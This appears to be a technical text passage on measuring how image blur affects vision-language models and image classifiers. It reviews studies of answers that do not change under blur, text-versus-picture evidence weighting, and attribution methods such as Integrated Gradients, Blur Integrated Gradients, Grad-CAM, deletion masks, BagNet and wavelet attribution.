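A vision-language model takes a picture and some text, usually a question, and writes an answer. Its vision encoder, an image network like those discussed so far, turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes together with the text. Because the language model was trained on vast amounts of text, some answers are more likely than others even without a picture. When asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, the model can answer "yellow" however blurred the photograph is.

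A flat degradation curve is therefore ambiguous. An image classifier's accuracy falls to chance at very wide blurs because the image is its only source of information about the answer. A vision-language model's accuracy falls only to the level that the text supports, which may be well above chance. If it is as accurate at σ = 16 as on sharp pictures, coarse visual features may be enough for the task, or the model may not need the picture at all. (The CLIP models in earlier blur tests also read text, but they received the same class names with every picture, so the words gave no clue to the right one.)

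According to *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models could answer many of the questions in early image question datasets from language alone, which inflated their accuracy. Later audits found such questions in popular benchmarks too.

### Answers that never change

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used blur to look for answers that don't depend on the picture. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and one LLaVA model on twelve benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times, once with the original picture (a 1 × 1 kernel) and once at each of seven levels of blur, with kernels of 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7, 11 × 11, 15 × 15, 31 × 31 and 61 × 61 pixels. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling could not change an answer.

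Single-level agreement is the share of questions for which the answer at one blur level matches the answer for the original picture. Consecutive agreement is the share for which the answer has matched at every level so far. For a single question, let E be 1 at a level where the answer matches the original and 0 where it doesn't. Consecutive agreement at level i is then

C(i) = E(1) × E(2) × … × E(i)

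In the paper's illustration, the answers at levels 2, 3, 6 and 8 match the original. Single-level agreement at level 8 is therefore 1, but consecutive agreement is 0 from level 4 onwards because the level 4 answer differs. Requiring consecutive matches is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A random answer to a yes-or-no question matches the original half the time at any one level, but random answers match at all seven blurred levels only once in 128 times.

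On most benchmarks, consecutive agreement at the strongest blur was still above 20% for every model, and on some it reached 40%. LLaVA usually kept more of its original answers than the Qwen models. It also stayed more accurate on heavily blurred pictures, so Zhou and colleagues think it may have memorised some benchmark answers during training.

The answer to one question stayed the same at every level of blur. The question was how much more it costs to take a car on one ferry than on another, according to a table of fares. The larger Qwen model wrote out its reasoning each time.

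| Kernel size | Fares in the model's reasoning (dollars) | Answer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 | 7 and 5 (correct) | 2 |
| 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 | 5 and 3 | 2 |
| 11 × 11 and 15 × 15 | 4 and 2 | 2 |
| 31 × 31 and 61 × 61 | 5 and 3, stated as an assumption | 2 |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote any fares. That is plausible for the blurred tables, where the fares are wrong but always differ by 2. It is less clear for the sharp table, because the model read both fares correctly and they are enough to give the answer. As with the cat's fur and outline, the answer may have had two causes, each sufficient on its own.

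Another case is better evidence that expectations affected the answer to a sharp picture. The picture shows cows eating grain, but the model answered "hay" at every blur level, and one reason it gave was that cows are known to eat hay. However, it may have just mistaken the grain for hay.

### How strong the strongest blur was

Zhou and colleagues give no σ for any kernel size, so their results can't be placed exactly on a σ axis. If they used the automatic setting in OpenCV, a widely used image library, σ was 0.3 × ((k − 1)/2 − 1) + 0.8 for a window k pixels wide. The window also limits how far the blur can spread, because a bell curve cut off at the window's edges can't spread more than a box blur of the same width.

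| Kernel size | σ under OpenCV's default (pixels) | Largest possible standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 × 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 7 × 7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 11 × 11 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 31 × 31 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| 61 × 61 | 9.5 | 17.6 |

In a photograph 640 pixels wide, a σ of 9.5 pixels is equivalent to about 3.3 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Yoshihara and colleagues' volunteers still recognised many objects at σ = 4. One of the twelve benchmarks, HR-Bench, uses high-resolution pictures. In a picture 4,000 pixels wide, the same blur would be equivalent to only about 0.5 pixels. Unless the researchers shrank the pictures first, some answers may have stayed the same because the blur left the necessary detail visible.

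### Why the unchanged answers are so accurate

RePOPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Overall accuracy generally fell as blur increased, but on the RePOPE questions where the models' answers never changed, accuracy stayed close to the level for sharp pictures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not penalise models for ignoring the picture.

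However, this stability comes largely from how they selected the questions. A question belongs to the unchanged group only if the model gives the same answer at the strongest blur as it does for the sharp picture. The group's accuracy under blur must therefore equal its accuracy on sharp pictures, and it can change from one blur level to the next only because questions leave the group.

Blur lowers accuracy only on questions whose answers change. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no questions falls from 90% to 60%, and 400 answers never change, 360 of them correct. On the other 600 questions, the number of correct answers drops from 540 to 240, so accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing because this group contains every question on which blur turned a right answer into a wrong one.

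A model that relies on the picture for every question when the picture is sharp could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 500 questions ask about objects that are present and 500 about objects that are absent. With sharp pictures, the model correctly answers 450 questions in each group, or 90%. When the blur becomes too strong, it answers "no" to everything, and its overall accuracy drops to 50%. The unchanged answers are the 500 that were already "no" with sharp pictures, and 450 of them, or 90%, are correct.

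The one-in-128 calculation doesn't rule out this case. It assumes an independent guess at each level, but a model with a default answer gives the same one every time. Consecutive agreement is therefore not a lower bound on how often a model answers sharp pictures from expectation alone, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it as one.

The measure does depend on how the questions are designed. HallusionBench has one set of questions that depend closely on the picture and another for which the picture is only a supplement. For both Qwen models, the unchanged group's accuracy fell much faster on the first set than on the second as blur increased.

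### Blurring only what the question asks about

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the picture relevant to the question, usually with σ = 20. A detection program looked for the object that the question names, and a second program outlined it. If the first found nothing, Zhang blurred the whole picture. The sensitivity measure compares the model's probabilities for its next word, p with the sharp picture and q with the blurred one:

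sensitivity = sum over all words of p × log(p/q)

The score is zero if the blur changes nothing. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions scored below 0.05. That cutoff still allows a noticeable change, since a fall in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% scores about 0.05 with natural logarithms.

When Zhang blurred only the relevant region, one model scored below the cutoff on 41.5% of 200 questions, compared with 6% when the whole picture was blurred. Language alone therefore can't explain most of the insensitivity to regional blur. The model may have inferred the answer from the surroundings, as in the earlier experiments with sharp scenes, or whole-picture blur may have shifted the probabilities because it was unfamiliar. The 6% is also compatible with the much higher agreement that Zhou and colleagues found, since probabilities can change a lot without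 changing which answer is most likely.

Questions that were insensitive for one model tended to be insensitive for others, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The same model could therefore have differently shaped blur curves on two benchmarks because one has more such questions.

Zhang also checked whether the vision encoders detected the blur. On 83 insensitive questions, a simple classifier using an encoder's output could tell blurred pictures from sharp ones 72–79% of the time, while the model's most probable next word changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang infers that the information reaches the encoder but not the answer. However, detecting blur is easier than extracting the detail needed to answer the question.

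Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence using pictures that contradict expectations, such as an animal with five legs. They trained classifiers to predict a count from each layer of the language model. In some middle layers, the classifiers gave the true count at least as much probability, on average, as the expected one, but the expected count dominated in the last quarter to third of the layers. A model can therefore extract a visual detail and still give an answer that doesn't depend on it.

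### Blur combined with noisy text

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) degraded pictures and text independently. Each of their 2,765 questions came with a passage that supported one answer and a picture that supported another. In one example, the passage describes a grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. They resized every picture to about the area of a 525 × 525 pixel square and blurred it with σ = 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. They also replaced between 0% and 100% of the passage's words with random ones, in steps of 20%. They tested four models on all 36 combinations of blur and word replacement.

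The preference score s is the logarithm of the text answer's probability divided by the picture answer's probability. Barua and colleagues tried to predict it with a simple sum:

s = π₀ + β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V

Here π₀ is the score when the model receives only the question. The evidence e_T is how much the passage changes that score without the picture, and e_V is how much the picture changes it without the passage. The weights β_T and β_V allow either source to have more or less influence when both are present.

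They fitted the weights on combinations with at most one degraded source and tested them on new questions with both degraded. The sum explained 80–86% of the variation in s for three models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that follows the more confident source did much worse. Letting the influence of one source depend on the other made almost no difference, so the models seem to add the two kinds of evidence rather than switch between them. The weights also worked nearly as well when they blacked out pixels instead of blurring them and made the passages vaguer instead of noisier.

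With undegraded inputs, the passages supplied on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures, as expected, since a passage states its answer outright. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of pictures, while the other two models mostly weighted text about the same as pictures or somewhat more. A model can therefore follow the text even though it gives pictures more weight.

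Along a blur curve with fixed text, only e_V in the equation changes with σ. The answer flips when the picture's weighted evidence no longer outweighs everything else. The invented scores below use equal weights and no initial preference, with the signs reversed so that positive scores favour the picture's answer.

| Blur width σ (pixels) | Picture evidence alone | With a strongly opposing passage (−4.5) | With a weakly opposing passage (−1.5) | With a supporting passage (+1.5) |
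|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 0 | −4.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

The answer flips at σ = 3 with the strongly opposing passage and at σ = 12 with the weakly opposing one, both estimated by linear interpolation. It never flips with the supporting passage. The visual evidence is identical in all three cases, so the size of the visual features does not explain the fourfold difference in threshold width.

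The same applies to a question without a passage, with π₀ replacing the passage. Suppose the question alone favours the right answer by 0.5 and the sharp picture adds 6. The answer stays the same at every blur width, and Zhou and colleagues would count this as a sign that the model relies on language, even though the sharp picture supplied 92% of the score.

On scanned documents, a mild blur was enough to change Qwen3.5's preferred answer. The model leaned towards the picture's answer when the documents were sharp, but by σ = 2 it preferred the passage's. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the fine print, which even a mild blur makes illegible. Resizing had already shrunk the documents to about a quarter of their original width, so the blur was equivalent to nearly 8 pixels in the original scans. The weighted text evidence was also, on average, 0.95 times as strong as the weighted picture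 evidence, so a small loss of picture evidence was enough to change the preference. On photographs of real-world scenes, the ratio was 1.94, and the model favoured the text before any blur.

These scores compare two answers that the researchers supplied. When the models reasoned freely before choosing between the two answers, their choices matched the sign of the score in 75–82% of the cases where the order of the options did not change the choice.

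### One width and one task

Smaller studies that use a single blur width can suggest quite different conclusions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, described earlier, compared two compressed models at a nominal σ = 2, but its averaging window was only 5 pixels wide, which reduces the true standard deviation to about 1.3 pixels. Each model lost only 3 points, which looks like robustness, whereas the same nominal width reversed Qwen3.5's preference on documents.

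*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's dependence on images by how much blur lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average drop was 0.93 on questions about charts and 0.55 on questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. After ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions, the drops were smaller, at 0.54 and 0.34.

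The paper doesn't state the blur width, but the original model's results with a blank image, 0.97 and 0.52, were almost the same as with the blurred one. The blur evidently removed nearly everything the model had been using from the image. Such a test can show how much the image matters, but not which size of detail the model uses. The model also received the preceding steps of a worked solution as text, and these may already contain values from the chart.

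### Controls for a claim about scale

The most important control is to ask every question without its picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, removing the picture lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points on the basic version of the questions, so language alone could not account for most of the models' success. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) shows why this control is useful. Seven models fell to nearly chance without pictures, but most stayed well above chance with severely degraded ones. The degraded pictures must therefore still have contributed something. (The study calls one of its distortions "blur", but it mixes the picture with random noise.)

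The accuracy without pictures can then replace chance in the rescaling formula given earlier:

visual accuracy kept = (blurred − text only) / (sharp − text only)

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions with sharp pictures, 60% with blurred pictures and 55% with no pictures. Under blur, it keeps 64% of its advantage over chance (25%) but only 20% of its advantage over the text-only score. This blur is therefore well below the halfway threshold if the baseline is chance, but well above it if the baseline is the text-only score.

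A missing picture is an unusual input, and a model may respond by refusing to answer or defaulting to "no", so it helps to repeat the control with a blank picture and with a picture from another question, and to count refusals separately. Greyscale and partly masked pictures can help separate the effect of losing fine detail from the effects of losing colour or part of the scene.

To deal with default answers more directly, the experimenter can ask the same question about two pictures that require different answers, such as an ostrich with two legs and an altered one with three, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "two" then scores zero. If paired accuracy stays high at wide blurs, the text can't be the reason, because it is identical for both pictures.

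The experimenter should also record the probabilities of the candidate answers at each blur width and given the question alone. This would show whether the picture's influence is shrinking even while the answer stays the same. Repeating the measurements with several wordings of the question, and with and without any accompanying passage, shows whether the threshold width depends on the text.

As with image classifiers, σ has to refer to the picture the network receives. Some newer vision encoders accept pictures of varying size, so experimenters who use them need to record the final size of each picture.

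## Blur curves compared with attribution methods

A blur curve shows what size of detail has been blurred away when a network's performance falls. It usually covers a whole dataset, and it doesn't show where in an image the detail lies. Attribution methods usually produce a map for a single image, highlighting the regions that most influenced the result, according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025). Most of these maps don't show the size of the detail the network used. If a map highlights a cat's flank, the network may have used the texture of the fur, the curve of the back or just the colour.

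### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail. Suppose a score equals an input x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the score would be 0 if x were 0.

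Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image x′, which stands for missing information, to the actual image x:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the network's score and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the score. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

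The result depends on the baseline, which is usually a black image. A black pixel then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no attribution, even if the network relies on a cat's black fur. A baseline of random noise avoids this but can create structures that are not in the photograph. Xu and colleagues found that it produced spurious highlights around a starfish.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives no information about scale either. Every image on the path is a dimmed copy of the original, so coarse and fine patterns fade in together.

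### Blur Integrated Gradients

Xu and colleagues replaced the dimmed copies with blurred ones. Their path starts at an image so blurred that it contains almost no structure and ends at the sharp image. If L is the blurred image and α sets the amount of blur, the attribution of the pixel at (x, y) is

∫ from α = ∞ to 0 of (∂F/∂L) · (∂L/∂α) dα

The first factor is the network's sensitivity to that pixel at the current blur, and the second is how fast the pixel changes as the blur changes. The paper calls α the variance of the kernel, but its printed kernel is exp(−(x² + y²)/α)/(πα), which matches the Gaussian formula given earlier when α = 2σ². Setting α to 9 therefore gives a σ of about 2.1, rather than the 3 it would give if α were the variance.

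The second factor links the method to spatial frequency. Gaussian blur follows the equation for spreading heat, which in these units is

∂L/∂α = ¼ ∇²L

where ∇²L, the Laplacian, measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its immediate neighbours. Taking the Laplacian of a blurred image is the same as filtering the original with a single kernel, the Laplacian of Gaussian. Applied to stripes of frequency f, this filter has a strength proportional to

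f² · exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The first term removes very coarse patterns and the second removes very fine ones, so together they form a band-pass filter. Its peak is at f = 1/(√2πσ), or a period of about 4.4σ. At σ = 3 the path mostly restores patterns with periods near 13 pixels, and at σ = 6 near 27 pixels.

Adding the attributions of all pixels between two blur widths gives a simple result. By the chain rule, the sum from σ₂ down to a smaller width σ₁ equals

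score at σ₁ − score at σ₂

This is just the change in the network's score between two points on that image's degradation curve. An experimenter could therefore have found the ranges reported earlier (σ = 3 to 0 for the Maltese dog and σ = 6 to 3 for the steel arch bridge) without gradients, by blurring the images and recording the scores.

Blur Integrated Gradients adds a map for each range. For a picture of a jackfruit, the maps highlighted the stem and overall shape at wide blurs and the spiky texture at narrow ones. The relevant range also depends on the label. When Xu and colleagues applied the method to a violin recording, displayed as an image of sound frequency over time, the evidence for "violin" was mainly in the high notes and the evidence for "music" mainly in the low ones.

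The paper's formula approximates the integral with equal steps in α, which are equal steps in σ². With 50 steps up to σ = 20, the first blurred image has σ = 2.8, so a single step covers almost the whole range in which the dog's score appeared. Equal steps in σ would sample small blurs much more densely.

### Problems that remain

Because the sum over pixels is a degradation curve, it has most of the weaknesses of test-time blur. But it uses the score rather than the label, which helps when cues are redundant. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, it correctly assigns about 90% of the credit to the fur.

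However, Xu and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1, and using a probability as the score can reverse this result. In the logistic version of the example, the probability of "cat" starts at 0.5 for a completely blurred image and completes about 98% of its rise by the time the blur falls to σ = 4, before the fur becomes visible. The outline would therefore get nearly all the credit.

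Blur Integrated Gradients also still doesn't separate contrast from size. The earlier detector stops detecting a small bright spot and a large faint one at the same blur width, so the method would place both at σ = 8. Their position on the σ axis would not distinguish them, though the map would show where each spot is, and the spot's extent on the map might reveal the difference.

The method also calculates gradients on blurred pictures, which are unlike those the network was trained on. Completeness only guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in score, whatever caused that change. Xu and colleagues checked whether the network's mistakes along the path were sensible. For 50 images from each of 100 classes, they noted the last wrong label before the network settled on the right one, then measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of related concepts. The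 average distance was 8.59 steps with blur and 9.17 with a noise baseline. With blur, the most common last mistake for a lemon was a ping-pong ball. That confusion is natural, but the difference between the averages is small, and sensible mistakes can still result from using images unlike the training data.

The attribution map does help separate the effect of an object from that of its context, because the experimenter can add up the attributions inside and outside the object separately. This division becomes unreliable at wide blurs, when each pixel near the object's edge contains light from both sides. It also depends on the path from the blurred image to the sharp one. The object and background come into focus together, so the method has to split the effect of any interaction between them. Blurring them separately would show the interaction directly.

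Attribution by blurring can also miss colour. Blur doesn't change the middle of a large, evenly coloured area, so the pixels there get almost no attribution. The average colour of the whole picture survives even the widest blur, so it gets none. Xu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards shape. On a photograph of a baboon, their method emphasised the head and limbs, while Integrated Gradients with a grey version of the photograph as the baseline emphasised the pink face. *IG2* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the fully blurred baseline depends entirely on the input and carries no information about what would make the network choose another class.

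### Results on retinal disease

Fine detail matters in diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose signs include tiny bleeds and deposits on the retina. Xu and colleagues compared attribution maps with lesions outlined by people in 141 retinal images, and with boxes around the objects in 9,684 ordinary photographs. They scored the maps with an AUC that compares the attributions of pixels inside and outside the marked areas, and with F1, which measures the overlap between the map and the marked area.

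| Method | Photographs, AUC | Retina, AUC | Retina, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baselines | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

XRAI divides the image into regions and adds up Integrated Gradients within each one, which works better for whole objects than for tiny lesions. Blur Integrated Gradients had the highest AUC on the retinal images, but only by 0.003, and its F1 was lower than either version of Integrated Gradients. In one example, the noise-baseline version highlighted a bright spot caused by the camera, while Blur Integrated Gradients correctly did not.

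These scores measure only location, so they don't show whether the method assigned the lesions to the right scale. A network might also use something outside the outlines, and a faithful map would then score badly.

### What Grad-CAM can show about size

Grad-CAM, a widely used attribution method, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. This layer consists of many small maps that each show where a certain learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the maps together and enlarges the sum to the size of the image.

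The size of the original maps limits the detail. According to *F-CAM* (2021), a ResNet produces maps of 7 × 7 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell is 32 pixels wide. A highlighted area one cell wide could come from a feature 5 pixels wide or 30. It could also come from a larger feature, because each cell receives information from an area of the image much wider than the cell. In *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020), the smallest type of finding was smaller than one cell.

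*MalariAI* (2026) reports an extreme case, using a variant called Grad-CAM++ on 64-pixel pictures of malaria parasites. The last layer had only about 2 × 2 cells, and the share of the map that fell on the parasite was no better than chance. An earlier layer with 4 × 4 cells did better, but another layer of the same size did not, so resolution was only part of the problem. *FeatUp* (2024) instead sharpens a layer's output from 14 × 14 to 224 × 224 cells before calculating the map. This gives more precise locations, but even a perfectly sharp map would show only the extent of a region, not the size of the detail inside it.

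### Occlusion and the galaxy bars

Occlusion means covering part of a picture and recording how the network's answer changes. Abraham, Aniyan and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Bars in Galaxies using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, used it to check a network that identifies barred galaxies, which have an elongated band of stars across the centre. They placed a circular mask over the centre and enlarged it to cover 25%, 50% and then 100% of the bar. They chose a circle because the network might have mistaken a rectangle for a bar.

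The network still classified the galaxies as barred at 25% but changed its answer at 50% and 100%. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to use the bar. The test supports this, but the paper shows only three galaxies, and the mask also covered the bright centre. A round patch might resemble the round centre of an unbarred galaxy. Placing the same mask elsewhere in the picture would show how much of the effect came from the mask itself.

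The result is a kind of size measurement, since the outer half of the bar was not enough for the network. A blur test would measure a different size, because it depends mainly on how narrow the bar is, while occlusion depends mainly on how far it extends. Suppose a bar has a bell-shaped profile with a standard deviation of 20 pixels along its length and 5 across it, a ratio of 4. Because variances add, a blur of σ = 10 changes these to 22.4 and 11.2, which reduces the ratio to 2. At σ = 20 the ratio is 1.4, and the bar looks almost round.

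### Deletion masks

A fixed mask tests only the regions that the experimenter thinks of covering. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let a program search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score. Each pixel gets a value m, which is 1 if the program keeps the pixel and 0 if it deletes it. The program then minimises

λ × (sum of 1 − m over all pixels) + score after deletion

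where λ sets the penalty for deleting more of the picture. A deleted pixel needs some replacement, and Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, random noise and Gaussian blur. They preferred blur because the other two more easily create sharp false edges. Their blur width at a fully deleted pixel was σ = 10. (The formula they print blurs the pixels with m = 1, which is the reverse of what they describe. A later version of the method corrects this by making the blur width proportional to 1 − m.)

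The search can find surprising dependencies. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar, probably because many of the training pictures contained spoons. But without restrictions, the program often found masks that exploited quirks of the network, such as masks with intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a smooth mask of 28 × 28 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels, and shifted it slightly at random during the search. This makes the mask more trustworthy but limits how small a region it can pick out, and they found the method did poorly on very small objects.

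The blur width determines what counts as removed. A blur of σ = 10 halves the contrast of patterns with a period of 53 pixels and leaves much coarser ones nearly intact. The middle of a lawn 100 pixels wide stays green, so a network that recognises sheep by the green around them could still use that colour, and the mask would not highlight the lawn. A blur of σ = 4 could remove the texture of a cat's fur but not the cat's outline. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many such methods into a common framework, lists σ as a setting that the user chooses. Two people who choose different widths could therefore get different maps from the same network and picture, each correct for its own definition of removal.

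An experimenter could use this dependence by repeating the search at several blur widths and recording which regions first matter at each one. The result would combine a blur curve with a map, although each region's contrast would still affect the width at which it first matters.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, used a blur curve to choose how much to blur images. They blurred whole ImageNet photographs, 224 pixels wide, by increasing amounts and chose σ = 14 pixels, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell to zero. That blur halves contrast at about 3 cycles per image. The network can no longer use what remains in the image, although a retrained network might.

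They then used blurring to test four attribution methods. They ranked pixels by attribution, blurred the highest-ranked first and measured how fast accuracy fell. A patchwork of sharp and blurred pixels can itself confuse the network, so they also blurred each picture using masks calculated for other pictures and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. These masks have similar shapes but are unrelated to the picture's content. With 20% of the pixels blurred, the estimated effect of the patchwork was small enough for them to rank the methods. All four did better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did best.

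*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removed the arbitrary penalty λ. Its method fixes the share of the picture to keep, such as 5%, 10% or 20%, and searches for the region of that size that gives the highest score when the rest is blurred. The smallest share that scores as high as the whole picture measures how much of it the network needs. In one example, about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole, perhaps because the blur hid distracting objects.

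A kept region that covers 15% of a 224 × 224 pixel image has the same area as a square 87 pixels wide. The features inside it could be as large as the outline of an animal or as fine as hairs a few pixels apart. To find out which, the experimenter would have to blur the kept region as well.

### Networks limited to small patches

Another way to measure scale is to build a network that can't use features larger than a certain size. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one called BagNet by changing a ResNet-50 so that each of its final outputs depended on only a small square patch. BagNet calculates the evidence for each class in every patch and averages it over the image, ignoring where the patches are, so shuffling them would not change the result. Because the class score is the average of the patch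 evidence, that evidence is also an exact attribution map.

With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the right label was among the top five 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. With 33 × 33 patches, this rose to 87.6%. A network can therefore classify much of ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

Blurring removes fine detail, which BagNet keeps, and preserves the overall arrangement, which BagNet ignores. The network that Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned on their widest blur had a top-five accuracy of 88.4%, close to BagNet's, although that blur halved the contrast of patterns with a period of about 14 pixels. So neither the finest detail nor the overall arrangement is necessary for this level of accuracy. The two networks may still have used some of the same features, because patterns with periods between 14 and 33 pixels survive the blur and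 fit inside one of BagNet's patches.

The patch size limits the extent of each feature but does not act as a high-pass filter. Each patch still has an average colour, and averaging over patches reveals how much of the picture is blue or green. A BagNet can therefore use context. For example, it often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because many photographs show anglers holding up their catch.

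BagNet is a separate network with its own features, so it measures what information is available in an image rather than what another network uses. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that ordinary networks work similarly. In a BagNet, covering two widely separated patches lowers the score by the sum of the drops from covering each patch alone. VGG-16 behaved much the same for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

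They also covered the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a map marked as most important, about 13% of each picture. The table shows the average probability that remained for the network's leading class. A lower number means the map was better at finding the evidence. DeepLIFT is another attribution method that compares an image with a baseline.

| Network tested | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet with 17-pixel patches |
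|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.580 | 0.479 | 0.371 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

The BagNet maps did best even though Brendel and Bethge calculated them without access to the network they were testing. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same parts of the image as BagNets. They might still use those parts differently, for example by combining an eye in one patch with an ear in another. The remaining probabilities also suggest that the deeper networks depend less on any small set of patches.

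Patch-limited networks also work on some medical images, where the relevant signs are often small. *This actually looks like that* (2024) describes a network with 33-pixel patches that detected drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as the best unrestricted networks. In *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies the idea to chest X-rays, the most influential patches together formed the shape of the lungs. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) describes a network that combines information from distant parts of a retinal image. Its evidence maps still show locations, but the patch size no longer limits the scale of the information they reflect.

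### Attribution to wavelets

A wavelet is a short ripple with a definite position and size. A wavelet transform splits an image into components of different sizes, as does the starlet transform that cosmologists applied to maps of matter. Each component has a coefficient that gives its strength, and adding all the components restores the image exactly. At each level, the usual transform separates the fine detail from a smoother copy of the image, halves the size of that copy and repeats. Each level therefore covers about one octave of spatial frequency.

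*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) calculates attributions for these coefficients instead of pixels. The inverse transform W⁻¹ turns the list of coefficients z back into an image, so the network's score is F(W⁻¹(z)), and ordinary software can calculate its gradient with respect to z without retraining the network. Adding up the attributions at one level gives the importance of that scale, and their positions show where in the image it matters.

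One version uses the gradient alone, and another applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients. They measure different things. For the earlier classifier with one coarse and one fine pattern, the gradient is larger for the fine pattern, which agrees with the noise test. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives more importance to the coarse pattern, which agrees with the filtering test.

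With a baseline of zero, the second version also follows the same path as ordinary Integrated Gradients, because multiplying every wavelet coefficient by t gives the same dimmed image as multiplying every pixel by t. The two methods differ only in how they divide up the score. The network therefore receives dimmed images instead of blurred ones, but very dim images may be just as unfamiliar as blurred ones.

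The method is also less likely to confuse contrast with size. A large faint spot and a small bright one consist mainly of wavelets of different sizes, so they appear at different levels, and contrast only changes how much importance each level gets. Sharp edges are the main exception. The outline of a large object contains wavelets of every size, so importance at the finest level could come from either small textures or the edge of something large. The positions of the coefficients can often show which.

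Kasmi and colleagues averaged the importance of each scale over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A ResNet with ordinary training relied more on fine scales than three ResNets trained on adversarial perturbations to make them more robust. This agrees with earlier filtering experiments, but they needed only one set of attributions per picture instead of many filtered copies.

They also tested the maps by inserting or deleting the most important components first. With a good map, the network's score should rise quickly with insertion and fall quickly with deletion. On an EfficientNet, the path version reached 0.447 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.049 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.364 and 0.303 for Grad-CAM. These results show that the coefficients with high attributions matter to the network, but the test doesn't directly check how attribution is split between scales.

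An earlier version of the method, from *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (2023), works without gradients. It masks different parts of an image's wavelet transform, reconstructs the image and measures the effect on the network. This requires many altered copies of each image. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) applied the method to a network that finds solar panels in aerial photographs. The ground size of a pixel was known, so the scales could be converted to metres, and 1 to 2 pixels corresponded to 0.1 to 0.2 m.

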